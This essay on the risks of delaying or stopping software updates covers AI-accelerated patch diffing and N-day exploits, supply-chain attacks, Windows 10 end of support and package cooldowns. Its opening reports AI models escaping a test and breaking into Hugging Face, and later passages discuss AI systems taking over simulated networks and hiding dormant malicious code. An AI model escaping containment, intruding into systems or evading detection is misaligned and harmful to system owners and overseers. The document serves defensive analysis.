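As of early October 2026, there were no public reports of an AI system seizing a major vendor's signed update channel, such as the one for Windows. The Trivy attacker could publish versions of an editor extension, which reaches far fewer computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models and datasets. Anyone able to alter the files there could reach a great many users. In its summary of the incident, Anthropic mentions access to Hugging Face's internal systems but no altered downloads.

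A test result from December 2026 suggests that AI systems already have some of the skills needed for a takeover. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had built to be difficult to attack. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of the company's research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

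The attackers who compromised SolarWinds also had to get into the company's systems before they could change its build. But AISI did not ask the models to alter a build or sign an update. The network was also easier to attack than a well-run vendor's would be, because no security staff were watching it, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

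An attack on a vendor could also have gone unnoticed, as the one on SolarWinds did for months. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure, the two it had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions themselves. Anthropic's first search of the records also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found only in August. The route of some real attacks is unclear. Engadget mentions an "AI-powered hack" that put some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days, but does not explain how the attacker got in.

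## What happens to a system that stops being updated?

A system that stops receiving updates keeps running the same code, so its owner may notice no difference at first. Later harmful updates will not reach it. Meanwhile, the vendor keeps releasing patches to other customers, and attackers can study those patches to find flaws in the code the owner still runs.

### How a patch reveals a flaw

A patch has to change the part of the program that contains the flaw. Using a technique security researchers call patch diffing, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, see which lines differ and work out what the programmer was trying to prevent.

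In the imaginary document viewer, versions 2.0 and 2.1 would differ in the few lines of code that display a file's title. An attacker who compared them would see that the new version treats the title as plain text, and might guess that the old one could run it as a command. To check, he could put a harmless command in a title and open the file in both versions. If only version 2.0 ran it, he would have found the flaw, and could replace the command with one that stole passwords. The law office, still running version 2.0, would be an easy target.

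Patch diffing is easiest when the source code is public. For a closed-source product such as Windows, attackers have only the compiled files that the computer runs. A decompiler can reconstruct something like the source code, but without most of the names and structure that make code readable. Attackers also have to tell the security fix apart from other changes in the same release. A vendor can make this harder by saying little about the flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, for example, restricts access to its internal reports on security problems. But no vendor can hide the change itself from anyone who can download the update.

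Writing an exploit for an N-day, a flaw that already has a patch, used to take specialists long enough for many owners to install the patch first. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives examples of the earlier pace. The ransomware WannaCry struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in equipment that companies use for remote access, took about two weeks. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant analysed 25 N-days and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

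WannaCry is evidence of how slowly people install patches. Two months after Microsoft released the patch, enough computers still had the flaw it exploited for WannaCry to spread around the world. NotPetya used the same flaw 105 days after the patch and still infected computers. WannaCry is a poor measure of how long patch diffing takes, because its makers used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

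### How fast an AI system can turn patches into exploits

Xiao and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could speed up this work. They started with Firefox because it should favour defenders. Its vendor releases fixes quickly, and the browser downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to apply them. If attackers could beat Firefox's update schedule, they could probably beat most others.

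The researchers chose 18 security patches for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. For each patch, a model received the changed lines, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and two working copies of SpiderMonkey, one with the fix and one without. The model did not get Mozilla's description of the flaw or the test Mozilla's programmers had written for it, and it had no internet access.

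The first task was to crash the unfixed copy with an input that left the fixed copy running. A crash shows that the model has found the right flaw and can trigger it, though it is not yet a break-in. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, succeeded with 14 of the 18 patches. It produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8 succeeded with 11 patches and Claude Opus 4.5 with only two. The researchers then gave three of the models 50 attempts at each patch. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt for seven patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

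The second task was to turn the crash into an exploit. The model had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript code cannot normally reach, which required taking control of the engine and running its own code. Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 wrote two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each.

The first of these exploits shows a problem that affects even people who update promptly. Mozilla puts a fix into its public source code before it releases the version of Firefox that contains it, in this case 18 days before. An attacker with a model like Mythos Preview could have had a working exploit within an hour of the fix becoming public, while ordinary users had no update to install until the release. The median gap across the patches in the study was 19 days. Updating on the day of release would have closed the hole,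 which would have stayed open indefinitely on a system that was no longer updated. Mozilla has since moved its small releases from monthly to roughly weekly.

For a harder test, the researchers used 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, each of which let someone with a limited account take full control of the computer. The model received the old and new compiled files, a decompiled version of the old code, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's short public notice about the flaw. Any attacker could put together roughly the same material on the day of a patch.

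Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, all within six hours and for about $2,200 of computing. It gained full control with eight of them for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model gained full control, though Opus 4.8 came close several times.

The researchers compared this with Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations and is probably faster than most alternatives. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and does not force a restart until day 11. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices had received the patch.

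The results also cast doubt on the idea of skipping only unimportant patches. Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and had rated 14 of the 21 as "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14, and gained full control through one rated "unlikely". An administrator who used the ratings to decide which patches could wait would be relying on forecasts based on what human attackers can do.

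An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so the risk rises quickly as an owner skips more patches. Mythos Preview gained full control with 8 of 21 patches (38%). If each skipped patch for this kind of flaw independently carried the same chance, the probability that at least one of *n* would give an attacker full control would be 1 − (13/21)*ⁿ*, or 76% for three skipped patches and 91% for five. Real patches are not independent, and most are for other kinds of flaw, but an owner who stops updating will soon have missed far more than five.

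### What the Anthropic study leaves out

Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's JavaScript engine as a separate program, so these results do not mean that Mythos Preview could have broken into any Firefox user's computer. In the full browser, the engine runs inside a sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking control of the engine, so an attacker would usually need a second flaw to get out. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the computer, for example because its owner has opened a malicious attachment. An attacker might be able to combine a browser flaw with a kernel flaw, but Xiao and colleagues did not test a complete attack. They point out that attackers in a real campaign also need time to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

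The timings also somewhat overstate the models' speed. Each covers only the fastest of three attempts, measured from the start of that attempt. An attacker could therefore get eight Firefox exploits in 12 hours only by working on all the patches at once, which takes money but little extra effort. The test was also retrospective, using Firefox fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. For Windows, the researchers chose flaws from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read about them in training, but the researchers do not say they did this for Firefox.

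Anthropic tested its own product with the safeguards switched off. A criminal using one of the company's public models would first have to get around those safeguards, but they would be less of an obstacle to a government with its own model or to an unsupervised AI system. The grading was fairly strict, since an exploit counted only if it worked on the unfixed version and failed on the fixed one.

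Xiao and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview failed to gain full control with 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, and it worked in a test environment that experts had built for it. However, Anthropic has since released newer models, such as Mythos 5, that are probably better at this work.

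### How fast attackers and organisations have moved so far

Two large annual reports on attacks in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, show how quickly attackers exploited flaws and how quickly organisations repaired them. People often quote the two reports' figures side by side, even though they measure different things.

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for its clients, reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers began using a vulnerability before the vendor released a patch.

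Even when the mean time from patch to exploitation is negative, most patches may still come early enough to matter. Suppose attackers exploited nine flaws 10 days after their patches came out, and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch. The mean would be −7 days, yet an owner who installed every patch within a week would have closed nine of the ten flaws in time.

A patch can also help after attacks have begun, because more attackers tend to join in. Mandiant reports that at least four groups had probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP released a patch in April 2025. Six more groups exploited it afterwards. At least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a system for sharing documents, before Microsoft released patches in July, and three more did so later. The new attackers may have learned about the flaws from the patches, from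 public descriptions or from one another. Organisations that did not install the patches remained open to both the original attackers and the new ones.

The other report is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) by the telecommunications company Verizon, which collects data from almost a hundred contributors. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, not counting breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. This was the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords. Mandiant's figure was similar, at 32% of the investigations in which it could identify the way in. Both companies' figures include zero-days, so they do not show how many break-ins prompt patching would have prevented.

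Verizon measured how quickly organisations repair the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations have strong reason to fix these first, but they fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws that scans had found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. They left 16% entirely unrepaired and fixed the remaining 58% on only some devices.

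The security firm Qualys supplied more than a billion records for part of this analysis. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives the firm's own account of the data, including a repair time that looks much shorter than Verizon's. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things.

| Measure | Starts when | Ends when | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit (Mandiant) | The vendor releases a patch | Attackers first use the flaw | Mean of −7 days (estimate for 2025) |
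| Time to full repair (Verizon) | An organisation detects the flaw | It has repaired the flaw on every affected device | Median of 43 days |
| Detection to closure (Abbasi) | An organisation detects the flaw | It repairs the flaw, apparently counting each device separately | Median of 9 days |
| Share still open (Abbasi) | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue | 28 days have passed | 35% of cases |

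An organisation could repair most of its computers within nine days but take 43 days to reach the last one, which may be enough to let an attacker in. The repair times in the table are not strictly patch gaps, because a patch may have been public for weeks before an organisation detected the flaw or CISA listed it.

Organisations were slower to make repairs in 2025, but they were not doing less. The median organisation had 16 of the listed flaws to repair, up from 11 a year earlier. According to Abbasi, the number of cases across all the organisations in the data rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025. About 9% of these, or 47 million, seemed unlikely to be repaired soon. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can keep up. His employer, Qualys, has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Verizon also found what looked like a limit, with 60% to 70% of cases still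 open after a week in all four years of data.

Many organisations are therefore already running unpatched systems for weeks without having decided to. That was risky enough when most exploits came from people.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to the attacks of 2025. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that AI is shrinking the time attackers need to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours", but gives no measurements. Mandiant found that attackers were increasingly using AI, but did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The figures in both reports probably reflect how fast attackers moved before models like Mythos Preview.

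### Do attackers lose interest in old flaws?

Attackers often keep using old flaws, so an owner who stops updating can't count on them to move on to newer ones. Verizon examined 991 flaws from CISA's catalogue that attackers had used during the previous 12 months. Attackers used nearly half of these almost constantly, on an average of 96% of days. Four-fifths of this group had entered the public register of vulnerabilities before 2024, so owners had usually had about two years to install a patch.

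Attackers do abandon some flaws. Using six years of data, the report estimated how likely they were to return to a flaw they had stopped using. The chance of a new attack within the next month fell by about half after 30 days without one, then halved again by 90 days and once more by around nine months. After about a year without an attack, the flaw was no more likely to be attacked than one nobody had ever exploited.

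This pattern might not last. Verizon attributes it to the limited number of exploits attackers can develop and maintain at a time, and warns that AI could remove that limit. An attacker who can produce an exploit for about $2,000 has less reason to ignore an old flaw, especially one still present on thousands of machines that nobody updates. Xiao and colleagues expect industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household equipment to become more exposed for this reason. These devices are often difficult to patch, and N-days have historically done most of their harm there.

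### Windows 10 after October 2025

The end of support for Windows 10 has left many computers without updates. Microsoft's *Windows 10 has reached end of support* (2025) announced that the October 2025 security update would be the last for ordinary users. TechRadar's *Windows 10 end of life has been and gone* cites figures from the web-traffic analyst StatCounter showing that 41.7% of Windows machines still ran Windows 10 at that point.

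Owners could keep receiving security fixes by joining the Extended Security Updates programme. Under the original terms, given in MalwareTips' *Windows 10 Still on Over 40% of Devices*, consumers could pay $30 for updates until 13 October 2026. Companies had to pay $61 per device for the first year, and the price would double each year, for a total of $427 per device over the maximum three years. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had made the programme free for users in the European Economic Area, but that nobody knew how many people would join. According to runZero's *Winpocalypse* (2025), bugs prevented some people who joined from installing their first updates in November.

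Businesses have since moved away from Windows 10 quickly. Lansweeper makes software that keeps track of an organisation's devices, and its *Windows 10 holdouts carry three times the risk of Windows 11* found that Windows 10's share of its customers' Windows computers fell from a little over 40% when support ended to 16.9%. Healthcare, pharmaceutical companies and consumer retail accounted for many of the remaining Windows 10 computers, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 10 usage* (2026). Lansweeper's figures cover only organisations, so it is harder to say what has happened in people's homes.

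Windows Latest also reports 1,903 active vulnerabilities on Windows 10, compared with 652 on Windows 11. Lansweeper bases its claim of three times the risk on these counts, but the claim is too strong. Known flaws have built up much faster on the older system, but the counts do not measure how serious the flaws are, how many attackers have used them, or how much more often attackers have broken into Windows 10 machines. Lansweeper also says that none of the remaining Windows 10 machines will ever get official fixes for their accumulating flaws, which is not true of machines in the Extended Security Updates programme.

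Windows 10 users outside the programme are especially vulnerable to patch diffing. Microsoft still writes patches for Windows 10, and an attacker who obtains one from a paying customer's computer can compare it with the unpatched version to find the flaw it fixes. Patches for Windows 11 may help attackers too, because the two systems share a great deal of code and a flaw fixed in Windows 11 may still be present in Windows 10.

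### Old code with undiscovered flaws

Even if every vendor stopped publishing patches, a system that never changed would become easier to attack as people and AI systems discovered more of its existing flaws. A serious flaw can go unnoticed in a program for decades. An owner who stops updating therefore keeps the known flaws and an unknown number of undiscovered ones.

AI systems are now finding such flaws in large numbers. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of Firefox's code by Claude Opus 4.6, which found its first flaw after 20 minutes and 22 vulnerabilities within two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it repaired in 2025. Firefox is among the most thoroughly tested open-source programs, so less well-tested software probably has more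 undiscovered flaws. Claude had already found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in other open-source projects.

Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. Anyone who had stopped updating OpenBSD during those 27 years, believing that a version with a long record must be safe, would still have had the flaw.

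The effect of such a discovery depends on who makes it. If a vendor's AI system finds a flaw, the vendor can patch it, and customers who install the patch become safer. Customers who refuse the patch become less safe, because attackers can now use patch diffing to find a flaw that perhaps nobody knew about before. If an attacker's AI system finds the flaw first, both groups are exposed, but customers who update will be protected once the vendor also finds and patches it.

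Known flaws can also become more dangerous without any change to the software. When Ben Asher and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found in Firefox, it succeeded with only two, after several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000. Both exploits worked only because the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections, including its sandbox. The researchers concluded that Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but doubted that this would last. Three months later, Xiao and colleagues reported Mythos Preview's eight Firefox exploits. The two tests used different flaws and methods, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, an owner who in March had thought a flaw too hard to exploit would have had good reason to reconsider by June.

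A system that is no longer updated avoids any flaws that later versions introduce, and some people argue that this can make old versions safer. For an old version to be safer overall, this benefit must outweigh the harm from all its existing flaws that become public in the meantime.

Attackers sometimes prefer a computer that does not update. Some malware switches off Windows Update after getting in. This stops later patches from closing the hole it used, and can also keep Microsoft's antivirus program from receiving the information it needs to recognise new malware. On a computer that normally updates itself, an update service that has stopped without explanation may be a sign of infection. An owner who deliberately switched updates off would not get that warning.

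## How long can an update safely be delayed?

Delaying an update gives other people time to find out whether it is harmful, but it also gives attackers time to exploit the flaws that the update fixes. The best delay depends on how quickly each danger changes, so it can differ between two updates to the same program.

### Weighing the two risks

A short formula sets out the tradeoff:

risk of waiting *d* days = *m* × *S*(*d*) + *h* × *d*

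Here *m* is the chance that the release is malicious, and *S*(*d*) is the share of malicious releases still undetected *d* days after publication. *S* starts at 1 and falls as people find the malicious releases. In the last term, *h* is the chance, for each day of waiting, that an outside attacker breaks in through a flaw that the release fixes. The formula assumes that a malicious release and a break-in do equal damage, and that *h* is small and constant.

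To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1 release in 10,000 is malicious, and that 30% of malicious releases are still undetected after one day, 10% after seven and 8% after 30. Let *h* be 1 in 1,000,000 for a routine release that fixes only minor flaws, and 1 in 10,000 for an urgent fix. The table gives the risk for each delay, in chances per million.

| Days waited | Routine release | Urgent fix |
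|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 31 | 130 |
| 7 | 17 | 710 |
| 30 | 38 | 3,008 |

For a routine release, waiting seven days cuts the risk from malicious code from 100 per million to 10 and adds 7 per million from outside attacks, which makes it the best of the four choices. For the urgent fix, waiting a week adds 700 per million, far more than it saves, so the owner should install the fix at once.

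With the same values of *m* and *S*, installing at once is the best of these choices only when *h* is above 70 per million. A one-day wait is best between about 3 and 70 per million. Below that, a one-week wait is best, unless the release fixes almost nothing, in which case it can wait 30 days. One day is best over such a wide range because most of the detection in this example happens on the first day.

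Nobody can look up the values of *m* and *h* for a particular release. An owner can still roughly estimate *h*, for example by asking whether strangers can reach the flawed program over the internet. An owner who thinks a malicious release would do ten times as much damage as a break-in can multiply *m* by ten.

Waiting reduces risk only if *S* falls. A patient attacker can prevent that by making the malicious code do nothing at first, as SUNBURST did for its first two weeks on a customer's server. If *S* stays at 1, waiting has no benefit, and each day adds a little risk from outside. The risk for the routine release is then 100 per million with no wait, 101 after one day, 107 after seven and 130 after 30.

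A capable AI system could wait in this way, but it would steal nothing while its code was dormant, and the longer the code stayed in a public release, the more chances people would have to notice it. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor about a month after its first release because of an unintended side effect. Against a careful attacker, *S* would therefore probably fall over months, too slowly for a delay of a week or two to help much.

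In 2002, Steve Beattie and colleagues compared the risk of a break-in with the risk that a patch would itself be faulty. Their paper, *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, suggested that 10 and 30 days after release were good times to install a patch. They were considering vendors' mistakes, which customers usually notice and report, rather than sabotage by someone trying to stay hidden.

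### What a month's delay did for companies

The most detailed evidence on the risk of waiting comes from Di Tizio and colleagues, who compared update strategies using data on about 350 campaigns by 86 attacking groups between 2008 and early 2020. They studied five programs that many companies ran on Windows: Microsoft Office, Acrobat Reader, Flash Player, Adobe Air and the Java runtime. For each strategy, they worked out which versions a company would have had in each month, then counted the campaigns that exploited a flaw in one of those versions.

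| Update habit | Updates over 12 years | Campaigns that could have succeeded | Odds compared with the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update, in the month of release | 360 | 22–58% | 1–4.9 times |
| Every update, one month late | 357 | 58–64% | 4.9–6.2 times |
| Only after a flaw became public, one month late | 44 | 61–67% | 5.5–7.0 times |
| Every update, three months late | 350 | 72–75% | 9.1–10.5 times |
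| Every update, seven months late | 337 | 86–88% | 21.7–24.5 times |

Odds can make the differences look larger than they are. When the chance of compromise rises from 22% to 58%, the odds become 4.9 times as high, but the chance itself becomes only about 2.6 times as high. Both percentages assume that such a group has already decided to attack the company, so they don't measure how often that happens.

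Each result is a range because the sources usually gave only the month of an attack or an update. When both fell in the same month, the lower figure assumes that the company updated first, and the higher one assumes that the attack came first. For a company that updates within a few weeks, the true figure is between 22% and 58%. Someone choosing between a delay of one day and a delay of seven therefore can't tell from these data whether waiting a week adds almost no risk or nearly as much as waiting a month.

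The finding that a company could make do with 12% of all updates comes from comparing two habits in the table that both involve waiting a month. The 44 updates in the third row are 12% of the 357 in the second, and the two habits gave almost the same protection. But a company that can install updates within days, and so may be near the 22% figure, could lose a lot of protection by switching to the third habit. In the survey that Di Tizio and colleagues used, a quarter of companies updated weekly and 57.5% monthly.

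Their method probably overstates the absolute chances of a successful attack. It assumes that every campaign, once begun, continued until 2020, and counts a campaign as successful whenever the vulnerable version was installed, even if another defence might have stopped it. The researchers expect these assumptions to have less effect on the comparison between habits.

The strategy comparison covers only attacks through vulnerabilities, so it measures the risk of waiting but not the benefit of avoiding poisoned updates. The wider dataset gives some indication of that benefit. It includes five campaigns that came through a supply-chain attack and 162 that exploited at least one vulnerability. Until early 2020, these groups seem to have used unpatched flaws far more often than poisoned updates. The count probably misses some supply-chain attacks, because it relies on public reports and those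 attacks can stay hidden for a long time. It also ends months before anyone discovered the SolarWinds compromise.

### What faster exploits do to these results

The formula above assumes that outside attacks can begin on the day of release. For much of the period that Di Tizio and colleagues studied, attackers often needed longer. In their data, the first known use of a vulnerability came before publication in about 40% of cases, within a month afterwards in about 27%, and more than a year afterwards in one in ten.

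The owner can safely wait longer when attackers are slow. Suppose nobody can exploit the flaw that the urgent fix in the example repairs until 14 days after the fix is released. Waiting a week then carries a risk of only 10 per million, compared with 100 per million for installing at once, so even an urgent fix could wait that long. If attackers need less than a day to exploit the same flaw, the risk of waiting a week goes back up to about 700 per million.

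In Anthropic's study of N-days, Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in under an hour, which suggests that the grace period is disappearing for at least some flaws. The historical odds for a one-month delay are therefore probably too low for an owner who faces such a system. More of the flaws fixed in a given month would have working exploits before the month ended, so updating a month late should become even riskier compared with updating promptly.

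Faster patch analysis also makes it riskier to install only versions that fix publicly known flaws. A vendor may repair a flaw without announcing it. Human attackers rarely had time to check every ordinary release for such repairs, but an AI system could easily compare each new version with the last. An owner who skipped a release because it seemed to contain no security fix might then be open to attack through an unannounced flaw.

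### Cooldowns for open-source packages

Programmers who build on other people's open-source packages routinely delay updates for a short time, a practice known as a cooldown. Much of the argument for it comes from a November 2025 blog post by William Woodruff. Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* that Woodruff examined ten prominent supply-chain attacks from 2024 and 2025. In eight of them, the malicious release could reach victims for less than a week before somebody detected it. Woodruff estimated that a cooldown, which is free to set up, would reduce exposure by 80–90%.

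Ten attacks are a small sample. Even if Woodruff had drawn them at random, the true share of attacks lasting less than a week could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The list also includes only attacks that somebody discovered. It leaves out backdoors that are still hidden, which makes *S* seem to fall faster than it does.

There is good evidence that a short wait helps against the noisy attacks that have become common on package sites. In September 2025 an attacker tricked one maintainer into giving up his login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, these packages were downloaded more than 2 billion times a week in total. The malicious versions changed cryptocurrency wallet addresses in web applications and were available for about two hours.

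In August 2025, an attack on Nx, a JavaScript build tool, lasted four to five hours. Schneider reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that thousands of developers lost passwords and access keys in that time. The malware also tried to use AI programming tools on victims' computers to search for more.

In March 2026 an attacker hijacked a maintainer's account for axios, a package for sending web requests, and added a hidden dependency that installed malware. The malicious versions were available for about three hours, according to Heffner in *patch fast let it bake*, although the security firm Socket flagged them within about six minutes. Accounts differ on how long the attack on LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting programs to AI models, lasted. Schneider says the malicious releases were gone within hours, whereas Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software, gives a figure of about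 40 minutes, citing LiteLLM's own report. Secureframe adds that this was long enough to expose 434,000 automated build pipelines.

A one-day cooldown would have kept out all four attacks. The hours mattered because many projects install updates without anyone reviewing them. GitHub's Dependabot tool finds new versions of a project's components and proposes that the project adopt them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56.2% of the update checks that projects had set up in Dependabot ran daily. Other automatic tools merged about 8% of Dependabot's proposals.

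These results come from sites where anyone can download a new release and examine it within minutes. A commercial product such as SolarWinds' Orion goes mainly to its customers, so fewer outsiders look at each version. The backdoor in Orion went undiscovered for more than eight months, and the evidence from package attacks gives no reason to think that a week's delay would be enough for such software. A short delay still helps protect against accidents, because people quickly notice when a faulty update crashes computers.

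### Default waiting times

By August 2026, most of the main JavaScript and Python package managers had a cooldown setting. Nesbitt surveyed them and counted at least fourteen names for the setting across different tools. Some tools have turned it on for everyone, but their waiting times differ widely.

| Tool | Default wait | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, for automatic updates to editor extensions | 2 hours | Some trusted publishers, and updates that a user starts by hand |
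| pnpm 11 | 1 day | The user's list of exempt packages, which can grow automatically |
| Dependabot | 3 days | Security updates |
| Snyk's automatic upgrade proposals | 21 days | The user cannot change the length |

The two-hour wait in VS Code would have caught few of the attacks above. It would also have done little against something like the malicious Trivy extension, which was available for about 34 hours.

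pnpm's one-day default is less strict than it looks. According to NewReleases' *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, when the program selects a version that is too new, the default mode adds that version to the list of exemptions and continues with the installation. A programmer who wants pnpm to refuse the version has to turn on a stricter mode. Old software can cause a similar problem. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?*, an account of introducing cooldowns across a company, advises checking whether older package managers ignore the setting. If they do, a programmer could believe that a cooldown was protecting him when it was not.

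GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot in July 2026. It chose that length after reviewing 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026, and judged that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases among them. It acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

Some systems do not need a cooldown setting because they already separate publication from distribution. Homebrew, a package manager for Mac and Linux, does not offer a new version of a program until the change has passed automatic tests and a Homebrew maintainer has accepted it. A new package for the Linux distribution Debian normally spends 2 to 10 days in a section called unstable before it moves to testing. Nesbitt thinks that adding a delay to such systems would do more harm than good, because it would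 hold up patches that people had already reviewed. Human review can still miss malicious code, as it did when the XZ Utils backdoor got into Debian's testing section.

Before GitHub changed its default, few projects had chosen to wait. Among the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, Tanaka and colleagues found 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them, or 9%, turned on the cooldown. Adoption rose fastest in March and April, around the time of the axios attack, though the researchers did not test whether the attack was the cause.

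None of the 135 projects had dropped the cooldown entirely by the end of the study. Some removed it from certain components, usually because the setting had stopped Dependabot from working, and most of these restored it later. The study covered only about ten months, and many projects adopted the cooldown near the end of that period, so some may not yet have had an update whose delay caused harm. The study tracked which projects used cooldowns but did not measure how many attacks the cooldowns stopped.

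Seven days was the most common choice, accounting for 64% of the configurations that set a general delay. Its popularity is weak evidence that seven days is the best length, because many projects may have chosen it to clear a warning. In 43 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify a motive, the project was responding to a warning from a security checker, often one called zizmor. Nesbitt notes that zizmor flags any cooldown shorter than seven days by default.

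### What if everyone waits?

A cooldown protects its user only if somebody finds the malicious release during the wait. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that the people who find it are often victims, who serve as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" for more cautious users. He doubts that a whole community could follow such a rule.

There is a practical problem as well as a moral one. If only ordinary users ever discovered malicious releases, a seven-day cooldown for everyone would achieve nothing, because nobody would run a new release in its first week. *S* would still be 1 when the whole community installed it on day seven. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, argues that the windows Woodruff measured come from a time when most people did not wait, and may not hold once waiting is normal.

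Woodruff replies that security companies, not other users, find most of the malware. They make money by detecting malware early, so they will keep examining new releases whether or not anyone else installs them. He also thinks some people will always want the newest version immediately.

The recent cases partly support him. Socket flagged the malicious axios versions in minutes, and the 15 computers that ran Mythos 5's package on PyPI all appear to have belonged to security firms. But a scanner or an isolated test machine could recognise these attacks, whereas Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor only because he was already running the affected version. Universal cooldowns would therefore probably do little to hinder the detection of crude malware, but they could delay the discovery of a well-hidden backdoor by about the length of the cooldown.

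Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the download site holds each new release for a few days before publishing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release during that time. The site could also notify all of a project's maintainers that a release was waiting, so a maintainer whose account had been stolen would have a chance to stop it. This would make stolen accounts less valuable to attackers.

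One reader of Brockmeier's article pointed out that a queue is much like a cooldown with the default reversed, since people would have to opt out of the delay instead of opting in. This matters for anyone who never changes the settings. Another reader objected that programmers often publish a small library and use it in their own project a minute later, sometimes through a chain of three or four packages, and a queue would delay each one. Woodruff agreed that queues would be better but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from people who are used to it. When Brockmeier wrote in April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for a queue. The closest existing example may be gem.coop, a server for Ruby packages, where users can choose an address that holds back new releases for 48 hours.

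### New code under an old version number

A cooldown checks the age of a version, so an attacker can get around it by attaching new code to an old version's label. This is possible with GitHub Actions, the ready-made build steps that programmers share on GitHub. A project often requests an action by its tag, a label such as "v2" that points to a particular state of the code. Anyone who controls the action's repository can move the tag to different code.

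According to Schneider, attackers rewrote existing tags for the security scanner Trivy to point to malicious code. A project that used one of those tags could have fetched the malicious code the next time it ran its build. Even a 30-day cooldown would not have prevented this, because there was no new version to hold back.

Nesbitt describes a related gap in how Dependabot measures age. For GitHub Actions, it uses the date of the code that a tag points to rather than the release date. Code that is 100 days old but was released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day cooldown, even though outsiders may have had only one day to look at the release. An attacker could exploit this by preparing malicious code months in advance, or by giving it a false date, which the version-control system Git allows.

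A project can protect itself by requesting code by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the contents that no longer matches if they change. GitHub recommends a similar precaution for packages, a lockfile that records exactly which versions a project uses. Both methods keep the project on the same code until somebody deliberately changes it, so they stop patches as well as attacks. The project then has to decide when to update, and the two risks in the formula apply again.

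### Letting security fixes through

Most cooldowns can be bypassed so that urgent fixes don't have to wait. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) states that security updates will still open immediately. Dependabot also overrides the cooldowns in the package managers pnpm and Yarn when it proposes a security fix. Otherwise, the package manager could block the fix that Dependabot had just proposed.

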